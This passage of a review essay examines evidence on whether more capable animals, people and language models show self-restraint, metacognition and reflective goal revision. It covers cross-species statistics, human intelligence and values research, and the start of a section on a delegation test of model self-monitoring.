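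Six points is a small advantage. The simulated animal in the response-strength model had an advantage of up to 7.5 points without ever estimating its chance of being right. The pooled result makes it likely that these species decline tests selectively, but it gives no reason to prefer metacognition to the first-order explanations. Qu and colleagues say they cannot rule out simpler mechanisms.

They also looked for a relationship between the species' scores and their brain weight or number of neurons, and found none. With only four species, they were unlikely to find one, because a correlation among four data points has to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Treating each animal as a data point would not solve the problem, because there would still be only four brain sizes to compare. The result is compatible with a strong positive relationship between brain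 size and metacognition, no relationship, or even a negative one.

Qu and colleagues then compiled results from eight species that had a chance to look for information before choosing:

| Species | Animals that passed |
|---|---|
| Ravens | 100% |
| Western scrub-jays | 84.6% |
| Rats | 81.5% |
| Pigeons | 63.6% |
| Dogs | 37.5% |
| Dingoes | 33.3% |
| Horses | 0% |
| Arctic fox (one animal) | 0% |

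A horse has a far larger brain than a rat, but these figures may not refute the idea that capability brings metacognition, because an animal passed if it succeeded even once. That rule favours animals that had more attempts. Suppose an animal that understands nothing looks in the right place by accident on 30% of trials. Its chance of passing is 30% with one trial, 66% with three and 97% with ten.

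The statistical test has a related flaw. Qu and colleagues compared the pass rates with an expected rate of zero and found that the animals as a group did significantly better. Zero is the wrong comparison if animals sometimes pass by accident, and if they never do, a single pass would show that the rate is above zero without any test.

The pass rates also conflict with the paper's own discussion, according to which rats and pigeons passed the opt-out tests but failed to seek information. This may be partly because some of these animals took a simpler test, in which they only had to choose between an informative stimulus and an uninformative one. The ravens' perfect score is also hard to interpret, because Lambert and Osvath's ravens almost always looked, even when they had seen the food go in, and so would have passed any test that counted looking.

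The monkeys show more clearly that self-restraint and metacognition don't always go together. Capuchins beat rhesus macaques on the cylinder task by 16 points, but macaques are much better at declining tests they are likely to fail. If both abilities simply rose with general capability, the same species should do better on both. If capuchins are worse at declining tests because of their taste for risk, then a species' temperament can hide its rank even in the best-studied tests.

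### Whether species have a general level of capability

Ranking species by capability assumes that they have some general level of it. There is good evidence for such a level in people. Those who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this with a single factor called *g*, a weighted combination of each person's test scores. The weights are chosen to capture as much of the difference between people as possible, typically about 40%.

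The first factor can account for 40% of the variance even when the tests are only modestly correlated. If every pair among *k* tests has the same correlation *r*, the first factor's share is (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*, so six tests reach 40% with a correlation of 0.28. Six unrelated tests would still give 17%, so a small first factor is no evidence of general intelligence.

Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, review similar studies of animals. The best evidence comes from mice, in which *g* usually accounts for 30% to 40% of the differences between individuals. Mice with a high *g* also did better on tests of reasoning, such as working out by exclusion what an unfamiliar item meant, and fearfulness did not explain their scores. One study of rhesus macaques found a factor that accounted for 48% of the differences on six tasks. Burkart and colleagues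 think researchers still have to show, particularly for primates, that such a factor measures general intelligence.

Even a real *g* in mice would not show that species differ in general intelligence. Some mice may do well across tasks because they are healthier or pay more attention, and we could not infer from that whether a macaque is more intelligent than a mouse. The evidence for a general factor on which species differ is less direct. MacLean and colleagues found that primates with higher scores on their two tasks also scored higher on a "general intelligence" factor that other researchers had derived from reports of tool use, innovation, social learning and deception in the wild.

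Critics of Burkart and colleagues answer that such reports are a poor guide to ability. New Caledonian crows use tools in the wild and carrion crows do not, but experiments have not shown that the tool users are more intelligent overall. The critics also point out that psychologists build human intelligence tests from tasks that correlate with one another, so the common factor in them partly results from how the tasks were chosen.

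Bräuer, Hanus and colleagues argue in *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* (2020) that the idea of a generally clever species is misleading. Dogs readily follow a pointing finger to hidden food, whereas most apes do not unless they have spent a lot of time with people. Apes compete for food and rarely tell one another where it is, so they have little reason to expect help from a pointing finger. Bräuer and colleagues therefore do not conclude that dogs are cleverer.

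Profiles of this kind can be compatible with a general factor, just as a person with a high *g* can be bad at chess, but they make any single ranking depend on which tasks it includes. *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* describes a set of 16 tasks as the most comprehensive for primates. In these tests, two-and-a-half-year-old children beat chimpanzees and orangutans on most of the social tasks but not on the physical ones. Children would therefore rank well above the apes on a set weighted towards social tasks, and roughly level with them on one weighted towards physical tasks.

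Chappell (2016), in *Bird brains*, observes that brain measurements avoid this choice but raise others. The encephalisation quotient, or EQ, compares an animal's brain size with the size expected for its body. It ranks capuchins above gorillas, and *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* gives this pair as a case where ranking by cognitive ability reverses the order. In 2007, Robert Deaner and colleagues reported that overall brain size predicts the cognitive ability of nonhuman primates better than EQ. Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, reached a similar conclusion from 44 published analyses of primate brains. But elephants and whales have much larger brains than people, and ravens have much smaller brains than the macaques they outscore, so absolute size is hard to defend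 as a measure of cognitive ability except among fairly similar animals. The number of neurons may be a better measure, since some animals have far more of them in the same volume of brain.

A broad battery of tests seems the most defensible measure of capability for the question about goals, provided that each task suits the species being tested. The definition of capability leaves out reflection on goals, so the battery should also leave out tests of self-restraint and metacognition. Otherwise, those abilities would automatically correlate with the battery score. Absolute brain volume is a reasonable substitute for the battery when comparing primates with each other, but not when comparing a primate with a bird.

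### Twenty species and one comparison

Closely related species resemble each other partly because they inherited the same traits. If a researcher treats each species as independent evidence, a pattern can look much stronger than it is.

Suppose a researcher tests twenty species from two families. In one family, the ten species have brains of 8 cm³ on average and score 80% on some test. In the other, the averages are 4 cm³ and 60%. Within each family, brain sizes vary with a standard deviation of 1 cm³ and scores with one of 5 points, and the species with larger brains do no better than the rest. Across all twenty species, the correlation between brain size and score is

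(2 × 10) / √((2² + 1²)(10² + 5²)) = 20 / 25 = 0.8,

where 2 and 10 are the distances of the family averages from the overall averages. If the species were independent, chance would produce a correlation this strong less than once in ten thousand attempts.

But all ten species in the first family may have inherited both the larger brain and the higher score from one ancestor. If so, the researcher has observed only one event, in which two ancestral species came to differ in both traits. Two unrelated traits would differ in the same direction half the time. Similarly, finding ten tall, rich cousins in one human family and ten short, poor cousins in another would not show that height makes people rich.

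In 1985, the biologist Joseph Felsenstein proposed a solution called independent contrasts. The researcher compares neighbouring branches of the family tree with each other, instead of comparing each species with the overall average. If a trait drifts at random, the variance of the difference between two branches grows in proportion to the time since they split. The researcher therefore divides each difference by the square root of the two branches' combined length.

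Suppose that the two families separated 50 million years ago and that the species within each family separated 2 million years ago. One species has a brain of 9 cm³ and scores 78%, while a relative has a brain of 7 cm³ and scores 82%. Their combined branch length is 4 million years, so their contrast is 2/√4 = 1 for brain size and −4/√4 = −2 for score. In this pair, the species with the larger brain does worse. The difference between the two families gives a contrast of about 4/√96 = 0.4 for brain size and 20/√96 = 2 for score. (The combined length is about 96 million years because it runs from the point where the families separated to the points where each began to divide.)

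Twenty species give nineteen contrasts. Eighteen are within the families, where brain size and score are unrelated, and only one is between the families. Across all nineteen, the correlation is about 0.02, down from 0.8. The gap between the families is now unremarkable, because species that drift as fast as these do would be expected to differ by even more after 50 million years.

Researchers now more often use a regression that makes the same correction:

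*y* = *Xb* + *e*, with *e* ~ N(0, *s*²*C*).

Here *y* is the list of species' scores, *X* contains their brain sizes and any other predictors, and *b* gives the effect of each predictor. The errors *e* are what the predictors leave unexplained, and *s*² sets their typical size. Ordinary regression assumes that the species' errors are independent. This version allows them to be correlated according to *C*, a table of the fraction of history each pair of species shared. In the example, two species from the same family shared 48 of the last 50 million years, so their entry in *C* is 0.96. The entry for two species from different families is zero.

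The best estimate of *b* is then (*X*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*X*)⁻¹*X*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*y*, which gives near-duplicates less weight. Ten species whose errors all correlate at 0.96 provide about as much information about their family's average as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.96) = 1.04 independent species. The twenty species therefore give only two useful averages, enough for one comparison.

Ancestry does not always matter this much, so many researchers multiply the entries for pairs of species by a number, λ, which they estimate from the data. When λ is 0, related species are no more alike than the predictors imply, and the method reduces to ordinary regression. When λ is 1, they are as alike as random drift along the family tree would make them.

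MacLean and colleagues used this regression, so their result for brain volume reflects more than a difference between apes and all the other species. But if one ancestor changed greatly in both brain size and behaviour, that single contrast can still dominate the result. The method also needs enough species. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions* reports that an earlier study by the same team could not use the method with only five species. Qu and colleagues had four and mention no correction for ancestry.

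### Results that change with the data

Even with the right method, findings about brain size have depended on the dataset. Powell and colleagues in 2017 and Hooper and colleagues in 2022 both found that a relationship between brain size and a species' way of life could appear with one set of measurements and disappear with another.

Primate researchers have long disagreed about whether diet or social life led to larger brains. *Why big brains* reports that Powell and colleagues found stronger and more consistent links with ecology than with social life. Its own analysis also linked brain size to diet, but supported a role for two measures of sociality as well. In *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022) describe earlier results as equivocal and find that both matter.

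The results of cross-species comparisons can depend heavily on the analysis. Robert Deaner and Charles Nunn once tested whether brain size lags behind body size in primate evolution and found no evidence that it does. Dunbar (2026), in *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*, used updated data and different statistics and found a significant lag.

The data of MacLean and colleagues have had a similar history. The team found that primates living in larger groups did no better on either task. Dunbar and Shultz (2025), in *Self-control has a social role in primates*, reanalysed the A-not-B scores and concluded that self-control helps primates keep large groups together. They left out the aye-aye, a lemur, because they were unsure of its group size. They also replaced regression with a method that sorts variables into clusters, and A-not-B scores fell in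 the same cluster as group size and the distance a group travels each day.

Dunbar and Shultz did not correct for shared ancestry. They argue that earlier studies found the correction had no effect, and they got similar results when they averaged the species in each genus. But averaging within genera does not make chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans independent, and MacLean and colleagues found that closely related species usually did have similar scores. The correction matters if relatives remain alike after the analysis has allowed for brain size or group size. Dunbar and Shultz could be right that they do not, but they would need to estimate the remaining similarity in their own analysis.

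Dunbar and Shultz's other main conclusion is that only monkeys and apes have what they call strategic self-control, because no other group beat chance on the A-not-B task. The data covered only three species of bird and one of rodent. Samples this small can easily fail to beat chance even if most birds and rodents have the ability. They also say that the original study, by MacLean and colleagues, found a link between brain size and inhibition only in monkeys and apes, but it also found one in non-primates, for the cylinder task and for the average of the two tasks.

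These disputes are mostly about why large brains evolved, not whether capable species reflect on their goals, but they matter here because brain size is the usual stand-in for capability. If the relationship between brain size and group size, which is easy to count, depends on the dataset and method, then establishing how brain size relates to metacognition will require much better data than four species can provide.

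### Tests that suit some animals better than others

A captive raven may have lived around glass and clear plastic all its life, while a newly caught sparrow may never have encountered either. The birds Kabadayi and colleagues tested had all had experience with transparent surfaces. Their reanalysis of the earlier study's trial-by-trial results showed that zebra finches, song sparrows, swamp sparrows and orange-winged amazons had improved over the ten trials. These birds may have been learning what a transparent tube is, in which case their early errors were not failures of self-restraint.

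The A-not-B task has its own problems. Each animal had only one test trial, and the task depends on following a human hand. New Caledonian crows that had practised this did significantly better than crows that hadn't. Elephants may have scored low for a similar reason, since they have an excellent sense of smell and the task has to be solved by sight. But a researcher who excuses elephants for this reason should apply the same standard to species whose low scores fit the theory.

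Parrots are also puzzling. They are among the best animals at waiting for better food, yet *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation or is the cylinder task poor at measuring it?* examines their performance on the cylinder task. A low score can mean that a species lacks the ability, has never seen a clear tube or was tested with a tube of the wrong size. A high score is usually more informative, although an animal that isn't hungry might also go round to the open end.

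These problems can create a false link between capability and self-restraint. Researchers have studied apes, monkeys and crows for decades and learned how to design tests for them. If the species people already regard as clever get the best-designed tests, they will tend to do better on every test, whatever their real abilities. The same bias can hide an ability in a neglected species. Subias and colleagues call the small number of species tested a critical gap in research on metacognition and recommend giving different species standardised tests.

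Samples within each species are often tiny as well. In *The statistical fragility of animal cognition findings*, Mizuno, Pollo and colleagues examined 28 papers that each pooled many studies of animal learning, memory or decision-making. After correcting for the fact that striking results are published more often, they estimated that a typical study had only a 9% chance of detecting the effect it tested for. Studies that did find a significant effect overestimated its size almost eightfold on average.

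If a species has a true chosen-forced advantage of 6 points, and a small study measures it with a standard error of 10 points, the result will be significant only if the measured advantage is at least 19.6 points, more than three times the true one. This happens in about 9% of such studies. If the rest go unpublished, the published record will make the species seem impressively good at monitoring itself.

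Pooling studies helps only if those that found little or no effect are included. Of the 48 pooled effects that Mizuno and colleagues examined, 31 were initially statistically significant, and 18 of those were no longer significant after the correction. Qu and colleagues tested for missing studies and found no sign of them, but eleven papers are too few for that result to be reassuring.

Excluding animals that fail training can inflate results further. For example, a fair comparison of average crows with average apes would need to include the five New Caledonian crows that never reached Boeckle's final test.

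### Separate origins

Comparing traits that evolved separately in distant lineages avoids the problem of shared ancestry. The last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived more than 300 million years ago. If both crows and apes are good at holding back useless movements and most of their relatives are not, the ability probably evolved separately in each group.

MacLean and colleagues used the scores of living primates to estimate those of extinct ancestors. They inferred that performance rose gradually in the line leading to apes and independently reached a similar level in capuchins. Crows, coyotes (which scored 95%) and perhaps cats also do well on the cylinder task, so high scores seem to have arisen several times. This simple kind of self-restraint is therefore a good candidate for convergent evolution, and it evidently does not need a large brain.

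The case for metacognition is much weaker. The best evidence comes from rhesus macaques and chimpanzees, which might count as one case because their shared ancestor may already have had the ability. Capuchins split off earlier and do less well. A well-attested case in a bird or an insect would provide a second origin. Qu and colleagues report that five of six pigeons in one experiment and four of ten bees in another transferred the use of an opt-out response to new stimuli, but the earlier doubts about pigeons and bees apply to these results too.

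Only one evolutionary origin of metacognition is well established, so nobody can tell whether it came with greater capability or with something else about that lineage, such as its diet, social life or reliance on sight. Octopuses would be an unusually good place to look for a second origin. They have some of the largest brains of any invertebrate, and they play and use tools, but they live alone and die young. If an octopus could tell when it had forgotten something, that would show that metacognition does not depend on any trait unique to primates or on growing up in a group.

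### Differences between individuals

Comparing individuals of the same species avoids many of these difficulties. Two chimpanzees have the same kind of hands and eyes, so the same test suits both about equally well. If clever chimpanzees show more self-control than dull ones, ancient differences between lineages cannot explain the result.

Michael Beran and William Hopkins made such a comparison in 2018 with 40 chimpanzees. They used a task that separates choosing to wait from actually waiting, since an animal may choose the larger, later reward and then lose patience, as capuchins often do. According to *Self-control in crows, parrots and nonhuman primates*, chimpanzees that did better on this task also had higher general intelligence.

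Similar results have come from very different animals. In 2021, Alexandra Schnell and colleagues reported a link between self-control and learning in cuttlefish, which are molluscs related to octopuses. *Waiting for a better possibility*, a later paper by Schnell, Boeckle and Clayton, describes a study of ten Eurasian jays that did a waiting task and five tests of spatial memory, spatial relationships and learning. The more patient jays did better on the other tests.

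If the pattern is real, finding it in an ape, a bird and a mollusc is better evidence for a general rule than finding it in three species of ape. However, with ten jays a correlation must be at least 0.63 to be significant, so a study of that size can detect only strong relationships and will exaggerate moderate ones. With forty chimpanzees, the threshold falls to about 0.31.

The meaning of the correlation is also unclear. Most intelligence tests for animals require the subject to sit still, watch an experimenter and hold back from grabbing, so a patient chimpanzee could do better on them without being more intelligent. Hunger, health and familiarity with people could also affect performance on both waiting and intelligence tests. In humans, inhibition belongs to a group of mental control processes that correlate closely with *g*. Working memory belongs to the same group, and some researchers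 doubt that it can be distinguished from *g*. Waiting and intelligence may therefore be correlated because the tests partly measure the same thing.

Experiments could distinguish between these possibilities. Burkart and colleagues describe studies in which training mice to hold more in working memory raised their *g*, mainly by improving their attention. Researchers could similarly train some chimpanzees to be more patient, then check whether their scores on other tests rose. If so, patience would be contributing to those scores, and the correlation would be poor evidence that intelligence produces self-control.

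A pattern among individuals also may not hold across species. The cleverest jays may wait longest, while a species' average patience depends mainly on whether waiting helps it get food. The same mismatch could occur when comparing people with AI systems, or AI systems with one another. Many AI systems are related through shared training data or a common predecessor.

The cross-species datasets cover 36 species for holding back a useless movement, eight for looking before choosing, and only four for declining a test. None scores species on reflective goal revision. Nobody has tested another animal for it, so a dataset compiled today would have to leave the entry for every species except humans blank rather than enter a zero.

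## Human studies of intelligence, development and goal change

People leave religious orders, abandon careers they had wanted since childhood or give up meat because an argument convinced them, and many can explain why they now think they wanted the wrong thing. Some of these stories are probably flattering inventions, but it is hard to believe that all of them are, so humans can evidently revise their goals through reflection. It is much harder to learn from one species whether capability produces this ability.

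### One species and many possible causes

Since splitting from the chimpanzee line, humans have gained a brain about three times as large as a chimpanzee's, language, a culture that accumulates over generations, deliberate teaching and a very long childhood. Any of these might explain why people question their goals. Language lets people say what they want and ask whether they have a good reason to want it. A girl whose parents keep asking why she wants things may learn to ask herself. People learn about other ways to live through culture. A long childhood gives adults years to choose a child's goals for her, which leaves her more to reconsider later.

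Comparing humans with other apes gives only one independent contrast, and many traits differ in it. If humans scored 1 on tests of goal revision and every other ape scored 0, goal revision would correlate perfectly with language, schooling, cooking and having a brain of over a litre. No statistical method can separate the effects of causes that always occur together. Neanderthals had brains about as large as ours and might have helped separate some of these causes, but they left no record of whether they revised their goals.

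*Emancipating Sexuality* compares the values of eight successive birth cohorts in ten culture zones, focusing on sexual freedoms. In every zone, later cohorts more strongly favour letting people choose how to live. The rise is steepest in the West and flattest in the Islamic East, sub-Saharan Africa and the Indic East, where people's opportunities are most limited. Genes barely change over eight cohorts, so the conditions people grow up in can apparently shift a population's values a long way without biological change. But scores on intelligence tests also rose in many countries over the twentieth century, so greater capability could explain part of the shift. The comparison is also weak evidence that individuals revised their values, because younger people may have held different values from the start.

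Culture may teach people to monitor their own minds. *Knowing Ourselves Together* proposes that people acquire metacognitive skill from others, and predicts that those who are good at imitating others and working out what others think should also be better at telling when they themselves are right. A twin study from Beijing Normal University offers some indirect support. According to Dolan (2024), in *Metacognitive abilities may be more influenced by environment than genetics*, upbringing and other surroundings may matter more than genes for metacognition, whereas general intelligence has a large heritable component. But twin studies usually count measurement error as part of the environment, so an unreliable test of metacognition would also make the environment seem more important.

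### What children check

Studies of children might help separate some of these causes, because children acquire different abilities at different ages. Beran, Decker and colleagues (2012), in *Uncertainty Monitoring by Young Children in a Computerized Task*, adapted an animal experiment for children of about four and a half. The children had to give blue presents to one cartoon mouse and pink ones to another, with colours running from pure blue to pure pink in 20 steps. A child who was unsure could give the present to a helper, who passed it to the right mouse. The 17 children in the analysis asked for help more often with colours that they tended to get wrong (*r* = −0.49). They earned a sticker for every five presents whether or not they were right, so the stickers didn't teach them when to ask. As with the dolphin, though, they could have treated purplish presents as a third kind that belonged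 to the helper.

Young children seem to monitor their memories before they can talk about them reliably. *From Comparative Studies to Interdisciplinary Research on Metacognition* (Proust, 2019) describes experiments in which children of about three and a half learned pairs of pictures and could skip memory tests. When they later had to answer every item, they were more accurate on those they had accepted than on those they had skipped. In another study, children of the same age rated their confidence on a row of smiley faces. Their ratings were no higher for pairs they remembered than for pairs they had forgotten, but they looked longer at the confident faces when they had answered correctly. Three-year-olds' skill at skipping trials did not detectably correlate with their understanding of false beliefs. These results suggest that children, like monkeys, can act on a feeling of doubt without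 having a concept of it.

O'Madagain, Helming and colleagues (2022), in *Great apes and human children rationally monitor their decisions*, tested whether apes and children would recheck a belief that new evidence contradicted. They showed 18 great apes, 64 three-year-olds and 66 five-year-olds two windowed boxes, one of which seemed to hold a bigger reward. After the subject chose a box, the experimenter turned both boxes to show the rewards through different windows. On some trials, lenses made the other reward look bigger in this second view. The subject could then look in from above before making a final choice. Apes and five-year-olds looked more often when the two views conflicted, but three-year-olds did not.

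In a second study, the subject watched a reward go into one box, and then a partner who could see inside chose the other. The experimenter had hidden the first reward in the floor of its box and put an identical one in the other box beforehand. Children, even three-year-olds, looked again more often when the partner's choice conflicted with what they had seen, but the apes did not.

Neither study showed a reliable difference between the groups in how they responded to conflict (*p* = 0.33 and 0.31). O'Madagain and colleagues found one when they pooled the two (*p* = 0.003). The evidence that three-year-olds respond more to a disagreeing partner than to conflicting views is strong (*p* < 0.001), while the evidence for the opposite pattern in apes is weaker (*p* = 0.037). The apes may also have had a good reason to prefer what they had seen for themselves, because they put little trust in their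 partners. When they had no information of their own, they followed the partner's choice only 63% of the time, compared with about 90% for the children.

When the evidence conflicted, subjects tended to look first into the box that the new evidence counted against. O'Madagain and colleagues infer that the subjects were comparing their old belief with the new evidence. A subject that just returned to the box it originally favoured would also look there first, but it would still need to remember which box that was.

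Apes rechecked conflicting views and three-year-olds did not, although only the children can talk. This kind of checking therefore does not require language, and it does not appear as soon as children learn to talk. The three-year-olds' response to disagreement fits Tomasello's view that human reflection grew out of cooperation. Tomasello was one of the researchers, and they had predicted this pattern.

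Young children can also notice that a source is unreliable. *Epistemic Rationality Begins Unreflectively* describes an experiment in which three- and four-year-olds heard one adult name familiar objects correctly and another call a shoe a ball. Many later rejected the second adult's name for an unfamiliar object. This looks like a response to an undermining defeater, though the children might just have formed a bad association with that adult.

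It is much harder to test whether children judge their own desires, because an experimenter cannot show a child that a desire was mistaken in the way that opening a box can show that a belief about its contents was false. A four-year-old who says she wishes she weren't scared of the dark has a second-order desire if she means it, but she may only be repeating what her parents say. An experimenter could offer her either a night light, which would satisfy her desire not to be in the dark, or a game that she believes will remove that desire by stopping her minding the dark. But she might choose the game only to sleep better, so her choice would not show that she thought the fear unworthy of her.

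### Childhood test scores and adult values

If capability makes people reconsider their goals, more intelligent people should do so more often. The studies that come closest to testing this compare children's intelligence with their values as adults. In *Bright Children Become Enlightened Adults*, Deary, Batty and Gale (2008) found that among 7,070 people born in Britain in 1970, those with higher general intelligence at age 10 tended to have more liberal and less traditional attitudes at 30, including opposition to racism, support for working women and trust in democracy. They call the association strong. Educational qualifications explained part of it, but occupational social class explained none.

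This result shows what values people held as adults, but not whether they had changed them. A bright boy who absorbed liberal views from his parents and never questioned them would count in its favour, while a bright girl who reasoned her way from liberal to traditional views would count against it, although only she had revised her values. Batty et al. (2010), in *Social status, cognitive ability, and educational attainment as predictors*, studied 8,804 people born in 1958 and took family background into account, but they also related test scores at age 11 to attitudes at 33.

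The part that education explains is also ambiguous, because people's qualifications don't show how education might have affected their values. Bright children tend to stay in education longer, and at university they may adopt the views of liberal friends and teachers. If they do, intelligence has affected their values by changing the company they keep. They may also learn at university to examine their assumptions.

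*Does social intolerance vary according to cognitive styles, genetic cognitive capacity, or education?* followed 960 to 1,679 Finns, depending on the analysis, for 15 years. Neither their cognitive performance nor a genetic score for cognitive potential was related to how intolerant they were of other social groups, but those with a less flexible style of thinking were more intolerant. *Do Smarter People Have More Conservative Economic Attitudes?* reports that several studies in the United States, Sweden and Denmark link higher intelligence to opposing redistribution or regulation, though the evidence as a whole is inconsistent. More intelligent people may have thought harder about taxes, or they may earn more and so have more to lose.

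According to *Demystifying the link between higher education and liberal values*, social and political attitudes form in childhood and early adulthood and then become fairly stable, though some change continues throughout life. Young adults also leave home, start work and make new friends, all of which are known to alter attitudes. Tegmark observes that people's goals change as they grow more intelligent, but their surroundings change in the same years, which is another explanation for the change in goals.

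Even a study that measured the same people's values twice could mislead. Researchers often express stability as the correlation between the two sets of answers. If everyone became more liberal by the same amount, the correlation would be perfect although everyone had changed. Careless answers lower the correlation and make values look less stable than they are. Suppose the true correlation between people's values at 20 and at 40 is 0.8, whatever their intelligence. If the answers of more intelligent people have a reliability of 0.9 and those of less intelligent people 0.7, the observed correlations will be 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The less intelligent group will seem to have changed its values more, only because its answers were less reliable.

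### Giving up goals and replacing them

Other researchers have studied what people do when a goal becomes too difficult. Riddell, Sedikides and colleagues (2025), in *A meta-analytic review and conceptual model of the antecedents and outcomes*, combined 235 studies of three responses: giving up a goal, taking up another, and being generally willing to adjust one's goals. The table shows how some predictors correlated with each response. Values in brackets were not reliably different from zero.

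| Predictor | Giving up a goal | Taking up another | General flexibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles and doubts about the goal | 0.14 | 0.11 | (0.05) |
| Support for the goal, such as personal interest in it | −0.13 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Optimism and good mood | (0.00) | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| Helpful or neutral personality traits | (−0.05) | 0.22 | 0.23 |

Riddell and colleagues sorted the predictors into ten categories, none of which is intelligence. The strongest correlations are with mood and optimism, and optimism does not require high intelligence. However, they rate the evidence as only low to moderate in quality, because most studies measured everything at one time, results varied widely and publication bias was likely. Most studies also relied on questionnaires about how people usually respond to setbacks, and cheerful people may describe themselves as more adaptable than they are.

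People who give up goals more readily report somewhat less stress, anxiety and depression, and those who find new goals also report greater wellbeing (*r* = 0.26). But most of these changes are not reflective goal revision. A woman who stops applying to medical school after three rejections may still think that medicine is the best career. Riddell and colleagues' definition of taking up another goal includes finding a new route to the same higher goal or settling for a smaller version of it, as well as choosing a new higher goal.

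People seem to find it harder to give up goals they hold for their own sake. *Self-Regulatory Responses to Unattainable Goals* found that people who pursued a goal because they valued or enjoyed it had more difficulty letting go of it mentally once it became unattainable. *You have to let go sometimes* reports that people give up subgoals more easily than higher-level goals, as long as the subgoals are not closely tied to the main one. These findings are roughly what Häggström's argument would predict, which is that an agent should drop means freely and protect ends. The support is weak, though, because the people in these studies were facing failure, and nobody had given them a reason to think their goals were bad.

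### Being able to reflect and being inclined to

The psychologist Keith Stanovich has argued for decades that intelligence tests measure how well people can think but not how readily they do so. In a standard example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, although they could easily check this and work out that it costs 5.

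Stanovich (2008), in *Higher-order preferences and the master rationality motive*, applies the same distinction to goals. To form a second-order preference, a smoker must be able to imagine not wanting cigarettes while she still wants one. Stanovich thinks this ability is separate from the motive that makes someone start criticising her desires. Following the philosopher David Velleman, he identifies this motive as the desire to act in accordance with reasons, and suggests that people differ in how strongly they have it. If he is right, a very intelligent person could be able to examine her goals but hardly ever do so.

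The evidence on how intelligence relates to rationality comes mainly from puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem and from tests of reasoning about probability. *What intelligence tests miss*, published by the British Psychological Society (BPS), gives correlations of roughly 0.20 to 0.35 between intelligence and performance on many such tasks. Noise in the individual tasks lowers these correlations. Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, used a statistical method that removes much of the noise and found a correlation of 0.54 among 331 people, which means that intelligence accounts for about 29% of the differences in rationality.

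Stanovich and his colleagues also use a more direct measure of the inclination to reflect, a questionnaire on actively open-minded thinking. Respondents say, for example, whether they think changing your mind is a sign of weakness. Stanovich and Toplak (2023), in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, report that scores on the questionnaire correlated with performance on all 20 parts of their own rationality test, and predicted performance on 17 of them beyond what cognitive ability did.

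Critics think that Stanovich exaggerates the gap between rationality and intelligence. Ritchie (2017), in a review of *The Rationality Quotient*, points out that Stanovich's own data show a correlation of 0.695 between the full rationality test and a short set of tests of the kind used to measure IQ. The short set therefore explains about 48% of the variance, and a fuller set would probably explain more. Ritchie also complains that Stanovich and his co-authors decline to ask whether their test predicts anything important in life that IQ does not. Dolan (2025), in *Twin study suggests rationality and intelligence share the same genetic roots*, reports that the psychologist Timothy Bates analysed data on 1,570 people from the Brisbane Adolescent Twin Study, who had done problems like the bat and ball as well as tests of vocabulary, numerical reasoning and pattern-finding. A single factor accounted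 for both sets of scores, and Bates concluded that the problems work as a good short IQ test.

Bates's result counts against using those problems to measure a separate disposition, but the twins did only a few of them, and the problems have correct answers that depend partly on arithmetic. The dispute is also smaller than it sounds. If two traits are normally distributed with a correlation of *r*, the person who is higher on one is also higher on the other with probability ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π. The more intelligent of two people picked at random will therefore be the more rational 68% of the time with Burgoyne's correlation of 0.54, and only 74% of the time with Ritchie's 0.695.

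Both sides mostly measure how people handle evidence and choose means, and some evidence suggests that this skill does not extend to the convictions people care about most. Myside bias is the tendency to judge arguments more favourably when they support one's own opinion. Stanovich and Toplak report that scores on the open-minded thinking questionnaire do not predict who avoids this bias, even though such thinking should protect against it. In one study, liberals and conservatives with high scores disagreed more about climate change than those with low scores.

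The wording of the questionnaire may explain this. Early versions asked whether people should revise their "beliefs" in response to evidence, and religious people scored much lower than others. When researchers replaced "belief" with "opinion", the correlation between scores and religious belief weakened from −0.42 to −0.20. Stanovich and Toplak think religious people had been thinking of their faith, while secular people had been thinking of beliefs they could give up as easily as a preference for Pepsi over Coke. Asking people how willing they are to revise their goals would have the same problem, because a person can sincerely say yes while thinking only of a minor goal, such as going to the gym.

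Stanovich does not assume that reflection improves people's goals either. A passage quoted in the forum post *Stanovich on CEV* compares reflection to repairing a boat at sea, where a sailor has to stand on some planks while replacing others and may be standing on a rotten one. A young man who joins a cult may judge his affection for his family by the cult's ideals and try to get rid of it. He has reflected on a goal and revised it, and his intelligence may only have helped him find arguments for doing so.

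Even if Burgoyne's correlation of 0.54 held for the inclination to reflect on goals, it would not by itself show that intelligence and goal revision rise together. By the formula given at the start for two linked correlations, the correlation between that inclination and actual goal revision would have to exceed √(1 − 0.54²), or about 0.84, to guarantee a positive correlation between intelligence and goal revision. With Ritchie's figure, it would still have to exceed 0.72. The correlation between intelligence and goal revision could still be positive without that guarantee, but researchers would have to measure it directly. They could test the intelligence of a large group of teenagers, ask what each of them wanted from life, and return every few years to find out what had changed and why. They would count a participant who had stopped wanting to be rich because she had come to think it shallow,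 but not one who had stopped because she had inherited a fortune.

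## Tests of self-monitoring in language models

Language models, unlike monkeys, can say that they have forgotten something, but such statements are weak evidence of self-monitoring because models learn from human writing, in which people often express doubt. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, therefore ignored what models say about themselves and used tests modeled on those designed for animals.

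### Passing a question to a teammate

In the Delegate Game, a model and a teammate try to get as many hard questions right as possible between them. The model first sees a record of how the teammate did on similar questions. It then answers each question or delegates it to the teammate, without having to state how confident it is. If the teammate is right 60% of the time on every sort of question, the model should delegate whenever its own chance of being right is below 60%.

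Ackerman had already given each model the same questions without a teammate, so he could check whether it delegated the ones it had got wrong. A model might do that just by delegating questions that look hard, such as long or technical ones. He therefore controlled for such features, including the model's own estimate, for some models, of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

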